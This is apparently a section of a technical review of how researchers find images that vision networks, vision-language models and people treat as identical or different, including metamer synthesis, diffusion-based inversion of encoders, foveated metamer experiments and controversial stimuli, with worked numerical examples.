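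Adversarial training makes an enormous difference at this layer when measured with metamers, but a much smaller one when measured with Stretch-and-Squeeze. Twenty-five people also sorted the Stretch-and-Squeeze images into 12 categories. They did best on the standard network's images when the method had stretched the late layer, and on the adversarially trained network's images when it had stretched the pixels.

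These results are compatible because the two methods hold different things constant. A late-layer metamer has to match all the activations in the layer, while a late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze image has to differ as much as possible in that layer and match only one output unit. In addition, the generator was trained on natural images, so it rarely produces noise.

Tausani and colleagues also applied their method to a CLIP encoder with an added classifier. Other networks recognised images from this encoder slightly more often than images from a similar encoder trained on labelled photographs, but people did not judge either set.

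### Inverting an encoder with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used one to test how well an attacker could reconstruct a private photograph from a network's activations. Their search adjusts the generator's input noise instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image that the generator can produce.

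Zhang and colleagues tested this on the output of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder with 100 ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.50 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Searching over pixels directly gave 0.11. They conclude that CLIP is "much easier to invert" than a classifier at the same depth, and suggest that it keeps more of the image because it has to support many different tasks.

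This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose. A vision transformer trained as a classifier scored only 0.02 at its eighth layer, but on a different set of photographs, and the networks differed in more than their training goal.

For the same classifier's fifth layer, the direct search scored 0.11, the same as for CLIP's output, while the diffusion search scored 0.91. The fifth layer evidently keeps far more information than the direct search found. A poor reconstruction can therefore be a fault of the search, and the direct search's equal scores don't show that the two stages keep equally little.

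CLIP's good reconstructions are consistent with the unrecognisable CLIP metamers that Feather and colleagues found, because a photograph's preimage contains the photograph itself along with any noise-like images that share its representation. A search that starts from noise tends to find the noise-like images, while a search restricted to realistic pictures can find only realistic ones.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion models to generate many different images from a single representation. Features that stay the same across the images are probably in the representation, while those that vary probably aren't. During training, self-supervised networks often have a small extra network on top, called a projector. Images generated from the projector's output varied much more than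 those generated from the main network's output. The main network had kept details such as an object's size and the background colours, although its training encouraged it to ignore such changes.

Most of these methods use one vector for the whole image. *FeatInv* (2025) generates images from the full grid of feature vectors instead, which is closer to what the language model receives in a VLM such as LLaVA.

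### What the generator adds

A prior is a preference for certain images, which can come from a regulariser or a generator. A prior learned from natural photographs makes the results look natural whatever information the model has discarded. Suppose an encoder outputs zero for every image. A diffusion model given this output would still generate sharp, realistic photographs, and people could name the objects in them. If half of the diffusion model's training photographs showed dogs, about half of its reconstructions of dog photographs would correctly show a dog.

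Zhang and colleagues' results show how much a prior can contribute. They took activations from a deep layer of ResNet-18 for photographs with simple backgrounds, and gave the generator a short description such as "blue sky" or "snow". The description raised the average SSIM from 0.02 to 0.59 with the same activations. The text may have supplied content that the network had lost, or it may have helped the search find content that was still there, and SSIM can't distinguish between the two.

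In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), a study of handwritten digits, people classified images made by earlier methods almost at random. The study added a diffusion model to make its images look more like real digits. This suited its aim of influencing people's answers, but adding such a model would be a poor way to measure what a network ignores.

The generator in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* combines a blurry view of the whole scene with detail from the places where the viewer looked. It could produce scenes that people judged to be the same as the original even when the detail came from random places. In those cases, the blurry view and the generator's knowledge of typical scenes must have been enough.

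A prior can also hide information that a network has kept. Nanda and colleagues repeated their search with random noise as the target instead of a photograph. The search could not reproduce the noise with the human-leaning regulariser, because that regulariser removes fine patterns. When they removed the regulariser, people judged the adversarially trained ResNet50's matches to be closer to the target than to the starting noise in 71% of cases for one type of noise and 94% for another.

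A researcher can estimate the prior's contribution by giving the generator representations of other photographs and asking people the same questions about the results. Only the improvement over this control is evidence about the representation. A researcher can also test the generator on pictures unlike its training images. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that a generator trained on an adversarially trained classifier's outputs for ImageNet could also reconstruct pictures from other datasets. The generator can't have been merely reproducing ImageNet photographs, although those datasets may still have much in common with ImageNet.

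It also matters whether the generator and people agree about what looks natural. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) measures how much a generator's prediction error changes when an image is altered to look less natural, then compares that change with people's ratings.

### When no two images match exactly

Some stages may have no exact metamers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in standard language models, with almost any weights, different prompts always produce different vectors at the last position. *QuoVLA* (2026) extends this to VLMs for a finite set of inputs, provided the steps before the language model never make two of them identical. Resizing makes some different images identical, so the result can't cover every photograph.

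Two images can also have representations that are different but extremely close. Suppose an image has two pixels, x and y, with whole-number values from 0 to 255, and a model outputs the number x + √2·y. Because √2 is irrational, no two images give exactly the same output. But the image (99, 0) gives 99 and the very different image (0, 70) gives about 98.995. Any later step that rounds to one decimal place will turn both into 99.0. If the pixels could take any value, whole lines of images would share an output.

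*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also stresses that such proofs concern finite sets of inputs. It therefore measures how invertible a model is in practice, including how far apart the representations of different inputs stay.

A metamer search never reaches an error of exactly zero, so it needs a tolerance. Cadena and colleagues allowed the average response to fall by 10%. In one of Tausani and colleagues' experiments, the matched unit's response was on average 34% below its value for the reference. Bordes and colleagues compared the generated image's representation with those of the original photograph and 50,000 other photographs. The original's was almost always the closest, but this ranking doesn't show how close the match was.

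The tolerance can affect the conclusions. In Tausani and colleagues' comparison, the average distance between the standard ResNet50's late-layer metamers and their reference photographs was 357, compared with 385 between two natural photographs from the same category. The metamers were therefore hardly closer to their targets than another photograph from the same category would be, and other networks may have failed to recognise them partly because the search had not found close matches. For the adversarially trained version, the average distance was 8 for metamers and 239 for natural photographs. Feather and colleagues reported much better matches for their own metamers.

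One way to justify a tolerance is to measure how much the representation changes when a photograph changes in ordinary ways that people don't notice, such as very light compression. Two representations that differ by no more than this match at least as closely as the model's representations of two images that look identical to people. The changes shouldn't be chosen to mislead the model, as those of Salman and colleagues were, because a tolerance based on such changes would accept almost anything.

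### Any match, a typical match or a natural match

Whether a model's matches look different to people can mean three things, and each needs its own way of choosing images.

| Question | How to choose the matches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does any match look different to people? | Search for the most different match, then show it to people | Failing to find one does not prove that none exists |
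| Does a typical match look different? | Draw matches at random from a stated distribution | The answer depends on the distribution |
| Does a natural match look different? | Generate many realistic images from the representation and keep those within the tolerance | The generator may supply content that the representation lacks |

One clear example is enough to answer the first question. Metamers made without a regulariser can provide one, as the unrecognisable CLIP metamers did. The adversarial regulariser is designed to find such examples. So is Stretch-and-Squeeze, but it searches only images that its generator can produce and matches only one unit.

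The researcher must specify how likely each image is before calling any match "typical". If all pixel values are equally likely, nearly every image is noise. If a stage discards much of the fine detail, a typical match for that stage will then also look like noise, even if people ignore the same detail. Random restarts don't solve this, because the search may favour some matches over others, as it did for the complex cell.

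Some networks allow exact sampling of images that share a representation. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes a classifier that can run backwards from its output to the image. Its output consists of the category scores and a second set of numbers that the classification ignores. Changing the second set and running the classifier backwards gives a different image with exactly the same scores. The researcher still has to decide how to choose the new numbers.

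The question about natural matches matters most for a VLM that will receive ordinary photographs. Repeated sampling, as Bordes and colleagues did it, suits this question best because a single realistic reconstruction could resemble the original by chance. People would then have to compare the samples with the original photograph.

Comparing generated samples only with each other can give a different answer from comparing them with the original image. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) describes a pilot experiment in which six people compared images made to match what people see in peripheral vision. At the setting tested, the generated images were metamers of each other but not of the original photographs. Three of the six people could tell the generated images from the originals well above chance.

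## When the map from image to representation is unknown

Most of the searches in the last two sections used a network's activations, and many also used its gradients. Researchers can't get either from a person, and outsiders can't get them from a closed commercial VLM, because they can only send it images and questions and read its answers. But researchers can still study both people and closed models by testing which images they treat as alike and which they tell apart.

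### What a complete list of matches would reveal

Suppose one observer has the forward map f, and a second observer outputs g(x) = h(f(x)), where h is one-to-one, meaning it never maps two different representations to the same one. Then g(x) = g(y) exactly when f(x) = f(y), so the two observers have the same metamers. Conversely, if two observers have the same metamers, pairing f(x) with g(x) for every image x gives a one-to-one function. Even a complete list of an observer's metamers would therefore determine f only up to a one-to-one recoding.

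The recoding can be much more complicated than the sums and differences in the rewired two-receptor eye. An eye that outputs A³ and B has the same metamers as one that outputs A and B. So does an eye that gives each pair of responses its own arbitrary number, even though nearly identical lights could then have very different numbers. A researcher can use matches to learn which distinctions the observer preserves, but not how the observer codes them or which of them are large.

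Researchers can learn more from thresholds for small differences, because random noise hides small differences before large ones. If the original eye's outputs all have the same amount of noise, a rise in A from 3 to 3.3 is as easy to detect as a rise from 1 to 1.3. For the eye that outputs A³ with that same noise, the first rise changes the output by 8.9 and the second by 1.2, so the first is much easier to detect. But researchers can use thresholds this way only if they know how much noise the outputs have. If the noise in the cubed output grew in proportion to 3A², the slope of A³, the two eyes would have nearly the same thresholds for small changes.

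The same argument lets researchers compare systems whose codes have nothing in common, because they can check whether a person and a VLM merge the same pairs of images without knowing h. If people merge every pair that a model merges, the model keeps every distinction people make, even if it also makes others, so some function could in principle turn the model's representation into theirs. If people reliably separate even one pair that the model merges, no such function exists.

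### Proposing a model of side vision

One way to study people is to guess their forward map, synthesise metamers of the guess, and test whether people can tell the metamers apart. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2023) did this for vision away from the point of gaze, where people see less detail. Its models divide the picture into overlapping regions that get larger with distance from that point, and keep only averages over each region.

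The luminance model keeps the average brightness of each region. The energy model also keeps the average strength of patterns at four orientations and six levels of fineness, for a total of 25 numbers per region. In both models, a parameter called the scaling sets the ratio of each region's width to its distance from the point of gaze.

Averaging over larger regions discards more information, so a model has more metamers at a higher scaling. The critical scaling is the highest value at which all of the model's metamers are also metamers for people. If the model keeps the wrong averages, its regions have to be very small before people can no longer tell its metamers apart.

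The team used 20 greyscale photographs, each filling about 54 by 42 degrees of the visual field. In each trial, an image appeared for 200 milliseconds with a grey bar across its middle. After a 500-millisecond blank, it reappeared for another 200 milliseconds with one half replaced, and the observer said which half had changed. Most points on the resulting curves average 4,320 trials.

The luminance model had a much lower critical scaling than the energy model, so people tolerate larger regions when the model keeps more than brightness. At its critical scaling, each model kept fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so people had failed to notice a loss of information.

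A model can pass this test and still differ from people by distinguishing images that look the same to them. Broderick and colleagues point out that adjusting the scaling can't always fix this. Raising it until the model merges all the images that people can't tell apart may also make it merge images that people can tell apart.

The metamers work only while the observer looks at the centre of the picture. Anyone who looks directly at an altered region can see the change. A standard vision encoder has no point of gaze and processes all patches in the same way, so a VLM that distinguishes the images in a pair may only be doing what a person could do by looking around. The experiment also depended on observers keeping their eyes still, but the team did not track their eyes. When one of the journal's reviewers objected, the team replied that its observers had experience of such tasks, but accepted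 the lack of eye tracking as a limitation.

### Why two synthetic images are harder to tell apart

Broderick and colleagues tested whether people could tell a photograph from its model metamers, and whether they could tell apart two metamers made from the same photograph with different starting noise. The critical scaling was higher for the second comparison. At a scaling of 1.5, the highest tested, people easily told a photograph from its metamers, but they had difficulty telling two energy-model metamers apart and could not tell two luminance-model metamers apart.

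For example, suppose a model keeps only the average brightness of a four-pixel region, while an observer registers the average and the spread (the pixels' average distance from that average) but not which pixel has which brightness.

| Region | Pixel values | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Match started from noise | 80, 120, 120, 80 | 100 | 20 |
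| Match started from other noise | 120, 80, 80, 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Match started from a second photograph | 60, 60, 140, 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Match started from a third photograph | 95, 95, 105, 105 | 100 | 5 |

All five regions are metamers for the model. The observer can tell the original from either noisy match, but not the noisy matches from each other. The search leaves noise wherever the model places no constraint, and people are bad at telling one sample of fine noise from another. A researcher who compared only the noisy matches might conclude that people retain only average brightness.

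Matching images synthesized from other photographs vary more in the information the model discards. When Broderick and colleagues used this method, the critical scaling for pairs of synthetic images fell, while performance in comparisons with the original did not change. These results come from one observer and 15 photographs. The gap between the two comparisons was also smaller for models that keep more statistics. It was largest for the luminance model, smaller for the energy model, and smallest for a texture model that other researchers had tested.

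When two noisy images look alike, the information that distinguishes them must be lost somewhere after the averages in these simple models. *A Foveated Model Of Visual Discrimination Based On Windowed Texture Statistics* (Kurzawski, Broderick and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated observer that compares images by the texture statistics of each region. This observer qualitatively reproduced people's advantage in telling synthetic images from natural ones.

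Broderick and colleagues chose white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, because it leaves visible flaws. They wanted the metamers to differ as much as possible from the photograph, to make the test as hard as possible for the model. The images they made from pink noise, which has less fine detail, had fewer flaws. Such images would be harder to tell from the photograph, which would raise the estimate of the critical scaling. They would suit a display that saves computing power by simplifying the edges of the picture, but they would make the model seem a better theory of vision than it is.

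Another reviewer asked whether the experiment confuses two reasons for failing to see a difference. The visual system may represent two very different lights or images identically, as in colour matching, or it may represent them slightly differently and lose the difference in noise. Broderick and colleagues agreed that these are separate, and answered that the two images in each pair always differed greatly in their pixels, which makes a trivial explanation unlikely. But two images with very different pixels can still have nearly the same representation, and the team acknowledges that both kinds of loss affect its curves.

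### Letting people's answers steer the search

The first strategy is limited because it tests only the metamers of the model someone proposed. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a photograph and changes it in steps. A neural network chooses the directions of change, and a person's answers are used to find how far the image can change before the difference becomes visible.

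They used an adversarially trained ResNet50 because people had recognised its metamers relatively well. For each of 1,000 photographs, they multiplied the responses of every pair of filters at each position and added up the products over the whole picture. These sums form a Gram matrix, which describes texture without recording where anything is. If one filter's responses at two positions are (1, 0) and another's are (2, 0), their entry is 1×2 + 0×0 = 2, and swapping the positions doesn't change it.

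Kamao and colleagues then used independent component analysis to reduce the Gram matrices to 100 components. They kept the three that explained the most variation at each of three stages of the network: the first layer, a middle layer and the final pooled layer. To move a photograph along one component, they changed its pixels over 50 steps of gradient descent while trying to keep the other components unchanged. This was fast enough to make new images during the experiment.

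Eight people took part over two days. In each trial they looked at a fixed point while three images appeared one after another to the side, each for 200 milliseconds. The first two were the photograph and its altered version in random order. The third repeated one of them, and the person said which. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and one mistake made it larger. This procedure settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 0.5, which means the person is right 70.7% of the time (√0.5 ≈ 0.707).

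The experiment had 54 conditions, combining three stages, three components, two directions of change and three distances from the point of gaze. Each condition had 25 trials. The table gives the average thresholds in standard deviations of each component over the 1,000 photographs.

| Stage of the network | 4° from gaze | 8° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle layer | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
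| Final pooled layer | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

The first-layer thresholds are so large that people missed changes greater than the difference between any two of the photographs on that component, which can be at most about 45 for 1,000 values with a standard deviation of 1. The units aren't directly comparable between stages, and Kamao and colleagues note that the components explain very different shares of the variation at each stage. They therefore also compared the images at threshold using four measures of image difference, including contrast and LPIPS. On all four, the first-layer images differed most from their originals.

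Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early texture statistics match human vision less well than its later ones. This need not contradict the metamer experiments, in which people recognised images matched at early layers but not those matched at late ones, because the two measured different things. The metamer experiments looked for images that the network represents as the same but people can tell apart, whereas Kamao and colleagues measured the extent to which people see images as the same when the network represents them differently.

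The result also applies only to peripheral vision. The nearest images were 4 degrees from the point of gaze, where people already see fine detail less well, and the network has no equivalent of this loss. Thresholds for the first and middle layers rose with distance from the point of gaze, while those for the final layer barely changed.

This search depends less on having the right model than the first strategy does, but the network still determines the search directions. Eighteen directions are very few for an image with tens of thousands of pixels, and Kamao and colleagues say these directions don't cover the whole space. Because the method starts at the photograph and stops at the first visible change, it is closer to measuring just noticeable differences than to colour matching. It would not find an image that is far from the photograph but looks the same.

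### Generating a scene from what someone looked at

The third strategy is to generate a new scene from the parts of the original that a person probably took in, then test whether people judge the two scenes to be the same. This does not require finding the boundary. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* describes the generator, MetamerGen, which is based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder DINOv2 turns the original into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, and MetamerGen keeps only those at the points where the person looked. It also gets a second set of vectors from a blurred copy of the whole picture.

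In the main experiment, 45 people saw 300 scenes while a camera tracked their eyes. Each scene disappeared after 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 fixations (pauses of the eyes). MetamerGen generated its version of the scene within five seconds, while the person looked at a blank screen. Either the original or the generated scene then appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person answered "same" or "different".

People accepted 29.4% of the scenes based on their own fixations. In a separate condition, 12 people accepted 27.7% of the scenes based on random points, which was not a significant difference. A second experiment with ten people tested the two inputs separately.

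| What the generator received | Generated scenes judged "same" |
|---|---|
| Fixated details and blurred picture | 54.5% |
| Blurred picture only | 45.8% |
| Fixated details only | 8.4% |

Most of the generator's success clearly came from the blurred picture. People accepted the full generator's scenes more often here than in the main experiment. The researchers think this is because the scenes made without the blurred picture were so obviously wrong that people became more willing to call the others the same. If so, the acceptance rate for a set of scenes depends partly on what other scenes people see. The rate at which people accept truly identical scenes would give a reference point. A rate of 54.5% is close to that reference point if people accept 60% of identical scenes, but far below it if they accept 95%.

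The team also looked for features that predicted the answers. DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, predicted them best, while the difference in pixel values had no effect. But a model combining eight measures explained only about 4% of the variation in answers. Generated scenes with stronger texture than the original also got more "same" answers. The researchers suggest this is because those scenes look more realistic. People giving these answers may be judging whether the picture looks like a real photograph more than whether it matches the one in memory.

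The scenes contained no people, printed text or clocks because the generator draws these badly. That was sensible, but the results therefore don't cover some of the things people notice most readily.

### Searching a model without its gradients

For models, researchers can use Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method from Tausani and colleagues that changes an image as much as possible while preserving the response of one unit, such as a unit that responds to cups.

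1. Record the unit's response to a reference image of a cup.
2. Draw 50 random lists of 4,096 numbers, and let an image generator turn each list into a picture.
3. Show the model each picture, and record its distance from the reference and the change in the unit's response.
4. Rank the pictures on both measures.
5. Draw 50 new lists near the best 30% of the old ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for up to 500 rounds.

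The ranking doesn't require deciding how much extra distance makes up for a larger loss of response. Suppose picture P is 200 units from the reference and loses 5% of the response, Q is 250 units away and loses 20%, and R is 180 units away and loses 10%. P is farther away than R and loses less of the response, so R ranks below it. Q is farther away than P but loses more, so neither is better on both measures and they share the top group. Within a group, the method puts the picture with the smaller change in response first, here P.

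The search has to reward both a steady response and distance from the reference. When Tausani and colleagues rewarded only a steady response, the pictures stayed about as far from the reference as the random starting images were. When they rewarded only distance, the pictures no longer excited the unit. When they rewarded both, the search on an adversarially trained network found pictures further from the reference than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. Most of the pictures in the study also excited their unit more than 99.9% of natural images did.

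The 25 people who sorted the results into categories each saw 540 images of things such as goldfish, candles, minibuses and cups. The images included photographs, pictures that excited a unit as strongly as possible, and pictures stretched at three stages of a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 20-millisecond blank and 200 milliseconds of noise. The person then clicked one of 12 buttons, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

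People recognised the pictures that most strongly activated the adversarially trained network's units about as well as photographs, but they recognised its stretched pictures less and less well as the stretching moved from the pixels to the later layers. The standard network's pictures were harder to recognise overall, although the gap narrowed at the late layer. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, so some may have got used to the look of the artificial images.

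One search can require 500 × 50, or 25,000, responses. With an open network, the search took about two minutes on the team's computer. A person judging one picture every two seconds would need almost 14 hours without breaks for a single reference image. Tausani and colleagues hope to use the method with recordings from an animal's neurons, where each picture produces a graded response, as in a network.

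A closed VLM usually offers no such unit. If it returns only the word "cup", a picture that barely passes as a cup gets the same response as one that passes easily. A researcher could ask about each picture 100 times with random sampling and use the share of "cup" answers as the response, but one search would then take up to 2.5 million queries. If the service reports word probabilities, one query per picture is enough. With either method, the researcher could stretch only the pixels or the activations of an open model, because the closed model's layers are inaccessible.

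### Hidden steps in a closed VLM

A closed VLM may shrink, crop or compress pictures before the encoder receives them. If the model answers that two different pictures are the same, this preprocessing may have removed the difference, so the answer may not be evidence about the encoder.

Researchers can test whether a service shrinks pictures without access to its internals. They can send pairs of pictures, one plain grey and one a fine checkerboard, and find the smallest squares the model can distinguish from grey. If they double the width and height of the pictures and the smallest detectable squares also double in width, measured in pixels, the service is probably shrinking everything to a fixed size. If the smallest squares stay the same, it is probably processing both sizes at full resolution. This test won't reveal every hidden step. For example, if a service lets the model crop and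 enlarge parts of a picture, much as a person can look more closely, the results will depend on whether the model does so.

A VLM's answers also vary from one query to the next. Suppose it calls one picture a cup 95% of the time and another 90% of the time. A researcher needs about 430 answers for each picture to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Turning off random sampling reduces this variation, but a remote service may still give different answers if it doesn't carry out the calculation in exactly the same way each time.

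A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A threshold search that takes a week may then combine answers from two models. Where the company offers dated versions, researchers can specify one. They can also repeat the same small set of image pairs every day and look for a sudden change in the answers. Once the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the experiment or try a new control, even with these precautions.

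### Borrowing an open model

Researchers can also make metamers with an open encoder and send them to the closed VLM. Like the brightness and texture models in the experiments on peripheral vision, the open encoder is a guess about the unknown forward map, and researchers use the images to test that guess.

If the closed VLM reliably tells apart two images that the open model merges, it keeps a distinction that the open model loses. It may still have strange metamers of its own, which this test could not find. The experiments on ten networks give good reason to expect that it does, because other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network. If the closed VLM answers "same", the two models may share an invariance, but that answer alone can't establish it.

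As in comparisons between networks and people, agreement on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that the open model is a good substitute for the closed one. Tausani and colleagues found that how well other networks recognised a network's stretched pictures depended on that network's architecture and training, and on which layer had been stretched. Outsiders often don't know a closed VLM's architecture or training.

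An open model is more useful for making test images than for predicting a closed VLM's answers. A researcher could make versions of a photograph that lose more and more information, as Broderick and colleagues did by enlarging their regions, and find the point at which the closed VLM first distinguishes them from the original. The result would still depend on the type of information the open model discards, but the limit would be measured from the closed VLM's answers.

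### Equal answers and equal representations

Two images with the same representation get the same answer to every question, apart from random variation. But an experiment covers only some questions, and images that get the same answers to those may get different answers to others.

For instance, suppose the two-receptor eye's only output is whether a light is bright, and the output is yes when A + B is more than 3. The lights (1, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 3) produce the responses (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the output is yes for both. The outputs match even though the representations differ, because the test is too coarse to separate them. Testing whether A + B is more than 5 would show the difference.

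Asking more questions narrows the possibilities slowly. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million patterns of answers, while the number of possible 336-by-336-pixel images has more than 800,000 digits. Questions about a particular difference are more efficient. If a VLM gives two pictures of a kitchen the same caption, the researcher can ask about the one cup that differs. Even then, no number of matching answers proves that the representations are the same.

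If a company provides word probabilities, researchers can use them to find differences that don't show up in the model's answers, as in the same-different tests. The gap between two images' probabilities is evidence of a difference only if it is larger than the variation between repeated queries of the same image.

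## Images built to separate one model from another

Two models can predict people's judgements of ordinary images equally well and still respond very differently to other images. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models of how different two faces look to people. On faces not selected to distinguish the models, all six predicted people's ratings almost as well as the consistency of those ratings allowed. The researchers then synthesised faces for which the models made conflicting predictions. On those faces, a network trained to recover a face generator's settings from an image predicted the ratings significantly better than the other five models. A second set of synthesised faces gave the same result.

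Researchers build these images in two main ways. They add a small distortion to a photograph and measure how easily people see it, or they synthesise a picture that two models classify differently and ask people what it shows.

### Predicting which small changes people will see

Suppose model A turns an image with two pixels, p and q, into the outputs 2p + q and p + 2q. Its Jacobian, J, lists how much each output changes per unit change in each pixel. Here the rows of J are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a small change ε to the image changes the outputs by Jε.

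Predicting a threshold also requires an assumption about the noise in the outputs. The simplest is that every output has Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, whatever the image. The outputs for the original and the altered image then form two bell-shaped clouds of equal width, with their centres ‖Jε‖ apart. An observer who makes the best use of these outputs has

d′ = ‖Jε‖ / σ, or d′² = εᵀJᵀJε / σ²

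The matrix JᵀJ therefore contains the model's sensitivity to every small change. Divided by σ², it is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely noisy data determine an unknown quantity.

For model A, JᵀJ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). For a given size, the changes with the largest and smallest effects lie along its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without rotating. One is brightening both pixels equally. The matrix maps (1, 1) to (9, 9), so the eigenvalue λ is 9. The other is brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount. The matrix leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so λ is 1. A change along an eigenvector reaches a d′ of 1 at a strength of σ/√λ. Model A therefore predicts that people need √9 = 3 times as much of the second change as of the first to reach that d′, whatever σ is.

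Now suppose model B outputs 2p − q and 2q − p. The table shows how far each model's outputs move for four image changes of the same size.

| Change to the two pixels | Change in A's outputs | Change in B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel only, (1, 0) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Second pixel only, (0, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Both brighter, (0.71, 0.71) | 3 | 1 |
| One brighter, one darker, (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 3 |

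The eigenvectors separate these models, which an experiment that changes one pixel at a time can't do. People's thresholds for the last two changes would show which model is closer to human vision.

For an image with 150,528 pixel values, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, too many to store conveniently, but a computer can multiply an image by the matrix without storing it. To find the most noticeable change, the computer starts with noise, multiplies it by JᵀJ, rescales the result and repeats. With model A's matrix, (1, 0) becomes (5, 4) and then (41, 40), which is already almost an equal brightening. To find the least noticeable change, the computer subtracts the largest eigenvalue from the matrix's diagonal and repeats the procedure. Most real models are nonlinear, so the computer has to recalculate J for each photograph.

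### Testing the predictions on people

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) took six photographs and generated the distortions that each of a range of models predicted would be most and least noticeable. In each trial, a person saw a photograph and a distorted version of it for one second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. They used 120 trials per distortion to find the strength at which the person was right 75% of the time. A model scored well if its "least noticeable" distortion had to be much stronger than its "most noticeable" one for people to reach that accuracy.

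The first experiment, with ten people, compared six layers of VGG16, a network trained to classify objects. The deeper the layer, the easier its "most noticeable" distortions were for people to see, as expected of a better model of human vision. But the "least noticeable" distortions, which should be hard to see, generally became easier to see too, so the early layers predicted human thresholds better overall. The deeper layers were insensitive to changes that people could see, as in the metamer experiments. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so many directions have an eigenvalue of zero, and the search for the least noticeable distortion could return any of them.

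In the second experiment, with 19 people, the team compared models fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted pictures. On ratings held back from the fitting, three models did about equally well:

- A generic four-layer network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings.
- A version of VGG16 with 13 fitted weights, one for each layer it used, reached 0.84.
- A model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex, reached 0.82 with 12 parameters.

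The 12-parameter model predicted people's thresholds for the eigen-distortions much better than the other two models, which did somewhat worse than early layers of the ordinary VGG16. Simplified versions of it also beat the other two if they kept some gain control, which divides each response by the brightness or contrast of its surroundings. Berardino and colleagues conclude that the biological structure helped the model generalise. The generic network had enough freedom to fit the types of distortion in the database without learning how people respond to other types.

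The test covers only six photographs, and only two of the many possible directions of change for each one. It also depends on the assumption that noise does not grow with the response. If it did, the predicted thresholds would change, as with the eye that outputs A³.

### Two distortions for a whole set of models

Comparing ten models this way takes 20 distortions per photograph. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to two, however many models are compared. The method divides each model's sensitivity to distortion u by its sensitivity to distortion v, takes the logarithm, and searches for the u and v that make this number vary most across the models. In the two-pixel example, with equal brightening as u and opposite changes as v, the number is log 3 = 1.10 for model A and −1.10 for model B. A third model that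 outputs p and q unchanged would get 0. Researchers could measure the same ratio in people, drop the models furthest from the human value, and make two new distortions for the rest.

In tests on two image classifiers, AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in the textured parts of a photograph, while ResNet50 was more sensitive to distortions in smooth areas such as plain backgrounds. Training on pictures with altered textures did not change this. Adversarial training made more difference than the type of network. Most layers of the standard versions were more sensitive to distortions resembling unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained versions were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

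Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues compared these distortions for four versions of the lateral geniculate model only by looking at the images, without measuring anyone's thresholds. They scaled each pair of distortions until one model was equally sensitive to both, so the two should look equally strong if that model is right. By this check, the full model and the simplest one seemed closest to human vision. This agrees only partly with the earlier thresholds, in which the full model did well but the simplest did worst of the four. A poor model can evidently get one pair of distortions about right, so a single round of this test may not be enough.

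Both methods are also limited to small changes. J describes a model's behaviour only for images very close to the original photograph, and a distortion that people can see may already be too large for it.

### Pictures that two models classify differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, introduced a test with no such limit. It builds on an earlier method that changed a photograph to raise or lower one model's quality score while holding another's fixed. For two models of digit recognition, the search looks for an image x in which model A detects a 7 but no 3, and model B a 3 but no 7. It maximises the score

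c(x) = min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

where p_A(7|x) is the probability that x contains a 7 according to model A. Suppose A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, while B gives 0.80 for a 3 and 0.05 for a 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, so the score is 0.80. If B also gave a high probability to a 7, the last term would be small and the score would collapse. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient, and the team wanted images with a score of at least 0.75.

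A person who sees only a 7 contradicts model B, one who sees only a 3 contradicts model A, and one who sees neither contradicts both, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 real handwritten digits. Images made to separate two ordinary classifiers were often meaningless to people, which counts against both models. The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the picture. In a second experiment, 60 people rated images made with seven models that classify small photographs. A model that combined classification with generative training predicted their ratings best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. These three did not differ significantly on the synthesised images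 alone. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

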